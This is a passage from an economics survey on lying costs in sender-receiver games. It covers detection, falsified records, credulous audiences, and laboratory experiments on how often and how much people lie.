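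The receiver cannot stop this by answering every warning with the action 0. A sender in state 0 gets 0 for telling the truth, so he would lose nothing if caught saying "0.1", and he might get away with it. To deter him, the receiver has to answer a false low claim with a high action, which a sender in a high state exploits. The action 0 suffices for every false claim only when detection is certain, because then no lie succeeds.

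Vague statements also fix the failure. Suppose a sender in a low state t says that the state is between t and an upper limit close to 1, and the receiver chooses the action equal to the lowest state the statement allows. A sender in state 0.9 who copies the statement "between 0.1 and 0.99" is now telling the truth, so he triggers no warning and gets the action 0.1. He can no longer get himself caught on purpose. Balbuzanov proves that, with such statements, full revelation is possible for every p above the same lower threshold of 0.042.

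His result shows that detection can support full revelation, but does not guarantee it. The two-interval equilibrium of cheap talk survives at every p below 1. If the sender says "0" in all low states and some other number in all high ones, nearly every claim is false, so the receiver learns nothing from a warning. If the bias is above 1/4, full revelation also fails at every p below 1. Even when full revelation is possible, it depends on drastic inferences about lies that never happen in equilibrium. A receiver who catches someone falsely saying "0.49" must conclude that the state is 1, and one who catches a false "0.5" must conclude that it is 0. The model allows these beliefs, but it is hard to imagine an investor or a judge reasoning this way.

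### The labour of falsifying records

A firm that wants to report false earnings may have to invent customers and invoices. Economists have studied this kind of cost mostly in contracts. Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg (1989) and Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare (1995) considered agents who can spend resources to distort what the other party observes. The cost arises whatever the audience believes, so falsification fits the definition of a lying cost better than anything else in this section. Unlike in the running example, the party who reads the report has committed to a contract in advance.

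A convex cost does not produce honesty even when the principal can commit to a contract. Suppose the contract pays the agent w for each unit he reports, and overstating by v costs him kv². He then overstates by w/(2k), so the principal can prevent all falsification only by setting w to zero, which means ignoring the report. If she wants pay to depend on results, she has to accept some falsification and allow for it when she sets the rate. The receiver in the running example likewise accepts the exaggeration and corrects for it by subtracting b/k.

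The labour of falsifying records may grow convexly because false records have to agree with one another. If each false invoice has to be consistent with every other, ten invoices require 45 comparisons and twenty require 190, so doubling the lie roughly quadruples the work. Falsifiers also start with the easiest entries, as Stein's managers start with the cheapest ways of bringing earnings forward.

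With other kinds of falsification, most of the cost comes at the start, so the total is close to fixed whatever the size of the lie. A forger who has copied a letterhead can write any number underneath it, and someone with access to a database can change 100 to 200 as easily as to 110.

A mixture seems most likely, with a fixed cost F for any lie and a further cost kv² that rises with the lie's size. With the payoffs of the running example, a sender who faces a trusting receiver loses b² if he tells the truth and at least F + kb²/(1+k) if he lies, so he tells the truth if F is at least b²/(1+k). At k = 1 this threshold is 0.005, half of what would be needed if the cost were purely fixed. But if the state can be any number, the familiar equilibrium in which he always overstates by 0.1 also survives as long as F is at most 0.02. Both equilibria are therefore stable when F is between 0.005 and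 0.02, and the sender loses 0.01 in the honest one and 0.02 + F in the inflated one.

### Listeners who believe what they hear

As noted above, exaggerating is risky when the receiver may take the message literally. This risk acts as a convex lying cost. If the receiver is credulous with probability q, the sender's expected payoff is

−(1−q)(a − t − b)² − q(m − t − b)²,

where a is the action of a sophisticated receiver. Dividing by 1 − q changes none of his choices and gives

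−(a − t − b)² − [q/(1−q)](m − t − b)².

This is the payoff of the running example with cost intensity k = q/(1−q), except that the cost-minimizing message is t + b instead of the truth. In the equilibrium with a constant overstatement, the sender exceeds that message by b/k = b(1−q)/q. Since that message already overstates the truth by b, his total overstatement is b/q. If half of all receivers are credulous, k is 1 and he overstates by 0.2. If one in a hundred is credulous, k is about 0.01 and he overstates by 10.

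When the states start at 0, the message rule is the curve from the section on the mechanism, shifted up by b. At q = 1/2, the sender in state 0.36 says "0.56" instead of the "0.46" he would say under a lying cost. A sophisticated receiver then chooses 0.36 and a credulous one chooses 0.56, each about 0.1 from the 0.46 he wants. If he claimed slightly more, his loss with the credulous receiver would cancel his gain with the sophisticated one.

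This cost has the most reliable shape of those in this section because it comes from the sender's own preferences over actions. It is convex whenever his loss grows at an increasing rate as the action rises above the one he wants. For the same reason, it disappears if he always wants a higher action. A seller who only wants buyers to pay more gains whenever a credulous buyer believes his exaggerations, so he has no reason to limit them.

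Kartik and colleagues point out that the receiver need not be credulous, as long as the sender believes, perhaps wrongly, that the receiver might be. The sender's fear that a lie would be believed then supports full revelation, and nobody is deceived.

A stock analyst who addresses a whole market and cares only about its average response also overstates by b/q, where q is the credulous share of investors, but for a different reason. His payoff is

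−((1−q)a + qm − t − b)².

A single receiver is either credulous or sophisticated, so the sender never gets exactly the action he wants and has to balance a gain against a loss. The analyst faces both audiences at once, and their responses average out to exactly what he wants, so he has nothing more to gain.

By Theorem 1 of Kartik and colleagues, exactly one smooth, non-decreasing message rule in a market reveals every state, and it is the rule the sender would follow if the sophisticated investors already knew the state. So the rule does not come from the differential equation. In state 0 he says "b/q", instead of starting at the message with the lowest lying cost and working up. By Sobel's definition his exaggeration is not a charade, because he would say the same to informed investors.

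The theorem also covers partly credulous investors, who discount claims by some rule of thumb. Suppose they make up half the market and expect 80 per cent of whatever number the analyst claims. In state 0.5 he needs them to expect 0.7, so he says "0.875". This works only if, for any number, some claim is high enough to make them believe it. If their estimates had an upper limit, the analyst would run out of useful claims, as he would on a scale with a top.

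This changes the argument for regulation. In cheap-talk models, a bank's conflict of interest hurts the bank too, so it should be willing to separate its research from its investment banking voluntarily. Kartik and colleagues observe that a bank with credulous clients can profit from deceiving them, so it may not separate the two on its own. Requiring the separation by law would protect credulous investors without leaving sophisticated investors worse informed, since they decode the reports anyway.

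### Do people mind lying?

The remaining source of lying costs is the sender himself. In a well-known experiment published by Uri Gneezy in 2005, one player knew how two options would divide some money, and the other had to choose between them without knowing the divisions. The first player could send a message saying either that option A would earn the second player more or that option B would. About four in five second players followed the message. Gneezy ran three versions with 75 pairs in each, and added a control in which a player chose between the same two divisions without any message.

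| Gain to the liar | Loss to the receiver | Senders who lied | Players who chose the same division without a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Fewer people lied for the money than took it openly, so lying has a cost of its own. Gneezy concluded from these results that people lie less when the lie does more harm, but players in the control also took the money less often when taking it did more harm. Among those willing to take the money, between 40 and 58 per cent were willing to lie for it (the third column divided by the fourth). Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik argued in 2009 that the results fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome.

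If they are right, Gneezy's data contain no graded cost of lying, only a prohibition that some people follow and others don't. The experiment could hardly have revealed anything else about the shape of lying costs, because its messages are either true or false, so a sender cannot exaggerate a little.

Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) ran a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with five states, the odd numbers from 1 to 9, and gave senders biases of different sizes. As theory predicts, less information passed when the bias was larger. But senders' messages were more informative than in the best cheap-talk equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. This happened even at a bias of 4, half the length of the scale, where theory predicts that no information will pass. A lying cost would explain this, but Cai and Wang explain it by limited reasoning. Some senders start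 from the truth and add what would benefit them against a trusting receiver, and some receivers reason only one or two steps further. On this account, messages stay informative without any distaste for lying, because people do not think the game through to its equilibrium.

One can separate the two explanations by changing whether a statement is a lie without changing the game. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, did this with 159 participants at Texas A&M University. In each round, participants played in groups of two workers and one "staffer". The computer made each worker an expert or a beginner with equal probability and told only that worker which he was. Each worker then chose one of two messages, and the two workers' messages determined their tasks and pay. The staffer earned $5 if the messages identified both workers correctly, $3 if they identified one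 and $1 if they identified neither.

A beginner's own earnings did not depend on whether he posed as an expert. But if his partner claimed to be an expert, the beginner's false claim raised the partner's earnings at the staffer's expense. Two beginners earned $4 each if both posed as experts and $2 each if both were honest.

Some groups chose between the messages "Option A" and "Option B", while others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". Beginners chose the message that identified them 20 per cent of the time with the neutral labels and 65 per cent of the time with the explicit statements. The share of workers who chose the expert's message in all ten paid rounds fell from 67 to 17 per cent. In another pair of groups, Brown and colleagues added a third message that left the question unanswered, and the explicit wording raised honest choices from 27 to 51 per cent.

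The strategic situation was identical under both wordings, so limited reasoning cannot easily account for the difference. People mind typing a false sentence, but how much they mind is less clear, because a selfish beginner gained nothing by lying and even a trivial lying cost should have stopped him. The 35 per cent who lied anyway were apparently willing to do so for the sake of a stranger's two dollars. As in Gneezy's game, only one size of lie was possible.

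### Small lies and big ones

Experiments on cheating do let participants tell lies of different sizes. In Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi's (2013) experiment, participants roll a die in private and earn as many Swiss francs as the number they report, except that a six pays nothing. Nobody can check a single report, but the experimenters know that each number should come up about a sixth of the time. Only 6.4 per cent of participants reported a six, which suggests that about 39 per cent were honest. Some 35 per cent reported a five, which paid the most, and 27 per cent a four. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi conclude that about a fifth lied as much as they could and that many others lied partially.

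A fixed cost of lying doesn't easily explain why some people falsely report a four, since anyone who has decided to lie should say "five". A convex cost does explain it, because the last step up adds the most to the cost. It can also explain the honest participants, because the numbers on a die are one franc apart. If overstating by v costs kv² francs, someone whose k is above 1 does not lie, someone with k between 1/3 and 1 overstates by one, and someone with k below 1/9 overstates by five if he can. A population in which k varies would therefore contain honest people, partial liars and complete ones, so we cannot determine the shape of the cost from the die alone.

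A lying cost that depends only on the gap between message and state should not change with whether anyone can check the state or with how likely each state was. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) tested both predictions in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*. Participants drew a number at random and could report any number, and their pay depended only on the report. The experimenters could find out afterwards what each person had drawn in some cases but not in others.

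The most common lie was the largest possible one, but some participants told smaller lies. These partial lies were more common when the experimenters could not observe the draw, and also when the highest number was less likely. A cost that depends only on the size of the lie predicts neither change, whatever its shape.

Both changes make sense if people want to look honest. When nobody can check, an observer has to guess from the report whether someone lied, and the highest number is the most suspicious. When the experimenters can check, they can spot a small lie as easily as a large one, so a liar may as well report the number that pays the most.

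How likely each number is can strongly affect which lies people tell. Suppose each participant draws a number from one to ten and receives as many dollars as the number he reports. He also loses reputation worth $5 times the probability, given his report, that he is lying. Suppose too that about 9 per cent of participants lie. If all numbers are equally likely, 73 per cent of the liars say "ten" and the rest say "nine". Claims of ten are then false 40 per cent of the time and claims of nine 20 per cent, so either lie is worth $8 after the loss of reputation. If ten instead has a probability of 1 per cent and every other number 11 per cent, the same number of people lie, but 13 per cent of them say "ten", 65 per cent "nine" and the rest "eight". In both cases some liars report less than ten, even though the calculation assumes that nobody minds a big lie more than a small one.

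*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experimental studies and also found that people lie surprisingly little. Brown and colleagues put the total at about 40,000 participants in 47 countries, who gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a game with equally likely payoffs from 0 to 5, honest people would earn 2.5 on average and complete liars 5, so this would mean average earnings of about 3.1. After running new experiments to distinguish between possible explanations, Abeler and colleagues concluded that the two main motives are a wish to be honest and a wish to be seen as honest.

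Responses to money also fit a simple convex cost badly. If each step up the scale pays w and a lie of v steps costs kv², the best lie is w/(2k) steps, so doubling the pay should double the size of the lie. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and Cheating*, report that higher stakes do raise the number of lies in games with a receiver, such as Gneezy's. Higher stakes had no such effect in earlier experiments where people only reported a private result. Kajackaite and Gneezy suspected that participants feared exposure, so they asked people to think of a number before rolling a die and then say whether the two matched. No observer could catch a lie in this game, and higher pay did produce more lies.

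The experiments support the view that many people bear a fixed cost for telling any lie, and that some of them avoid the largest lie to protect their reputation. They do not rule out a cost that also grows with the size of the lie, but partial lies are better evidence of concern for reputation than of convex costs.

### Would a wish to look honest produce full revelation?

Reputation costs depend on what the audience believes, so they are not lying costs in the sense of the theorems. In the inflated equilibrium, the receiver infers the state from the message, so he knows that every claim above the lowest is false. If the sender minds only whether people take him for a liar, every inflated claim costs him the same. He then has no reason to prefer a small lie to a large one, and the game reduces to cheap talk.

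The sender may also care how large his lie looks. Full revelation is then possible again, but for a different reason. Once the receiver has decoded a claim, the lie behind it looks the same size whoever made it, so a given claim carries the same reputation cost in every state, as burned money does. In the running example, full revelation requires this cost to equal 2bt. If the cost is the square of the apparent lie, the sender overstates by √(2bt), which is 0.32 in state 0.5 and 0.45 in state 1. In state 1 he loses 0.2, whereas under a true lying cost with k = 1 he would overstate by 0.1 and lose 0.01. His overstatement also keeps growing with the state instead of levelling off.

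An aversion to doing harm helps even less. If people lie less when the victim loses more, the cost of lying depends on the receiver's loss, (a − t)². Like the smooth deception cost discussed earlier, it shrinks the sender's bias without removing it, so the game is still cheap talk.

### An imposed cost

An experimenter could avoid guessing at people's inner costs by charging them for lies. The closest published test seems to be by Thomas de Haan, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2015), who let senders combine free messages with burned money. Senders mostly preferred the free messages. Those in high states began to burn money to make their messages credible only when their interests diverged further from the receivers'. De Haan and colleagues found that Kartik's model with lying costs fitted this behaviour very well. But the experiment did not impose a lying cost, because the amount senders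 burned did not depend on how far they had departed from the truth.

None of the experiments described here both charged senders a fee that rose convexly with the gap between message and state and allowed messages above the highest state. Such a test would be simple to run, since a computer draws the state and can calculate the fee. It would also measure any convex cost of lying that people already feel. If the experimenters impose k = 1 with a bias of 0.1, a sender with no inner cost of lying should overstate by 0.1 in high states. One with an inner cost of k₀ times the square of the lie should overstate by 0.1/(1 + k₀), so an average overstatement of 0.08 would imply a k₀ of 0.25. A sender with only a fixed distaste for lying would overstate by the full 0.1 or not at all.
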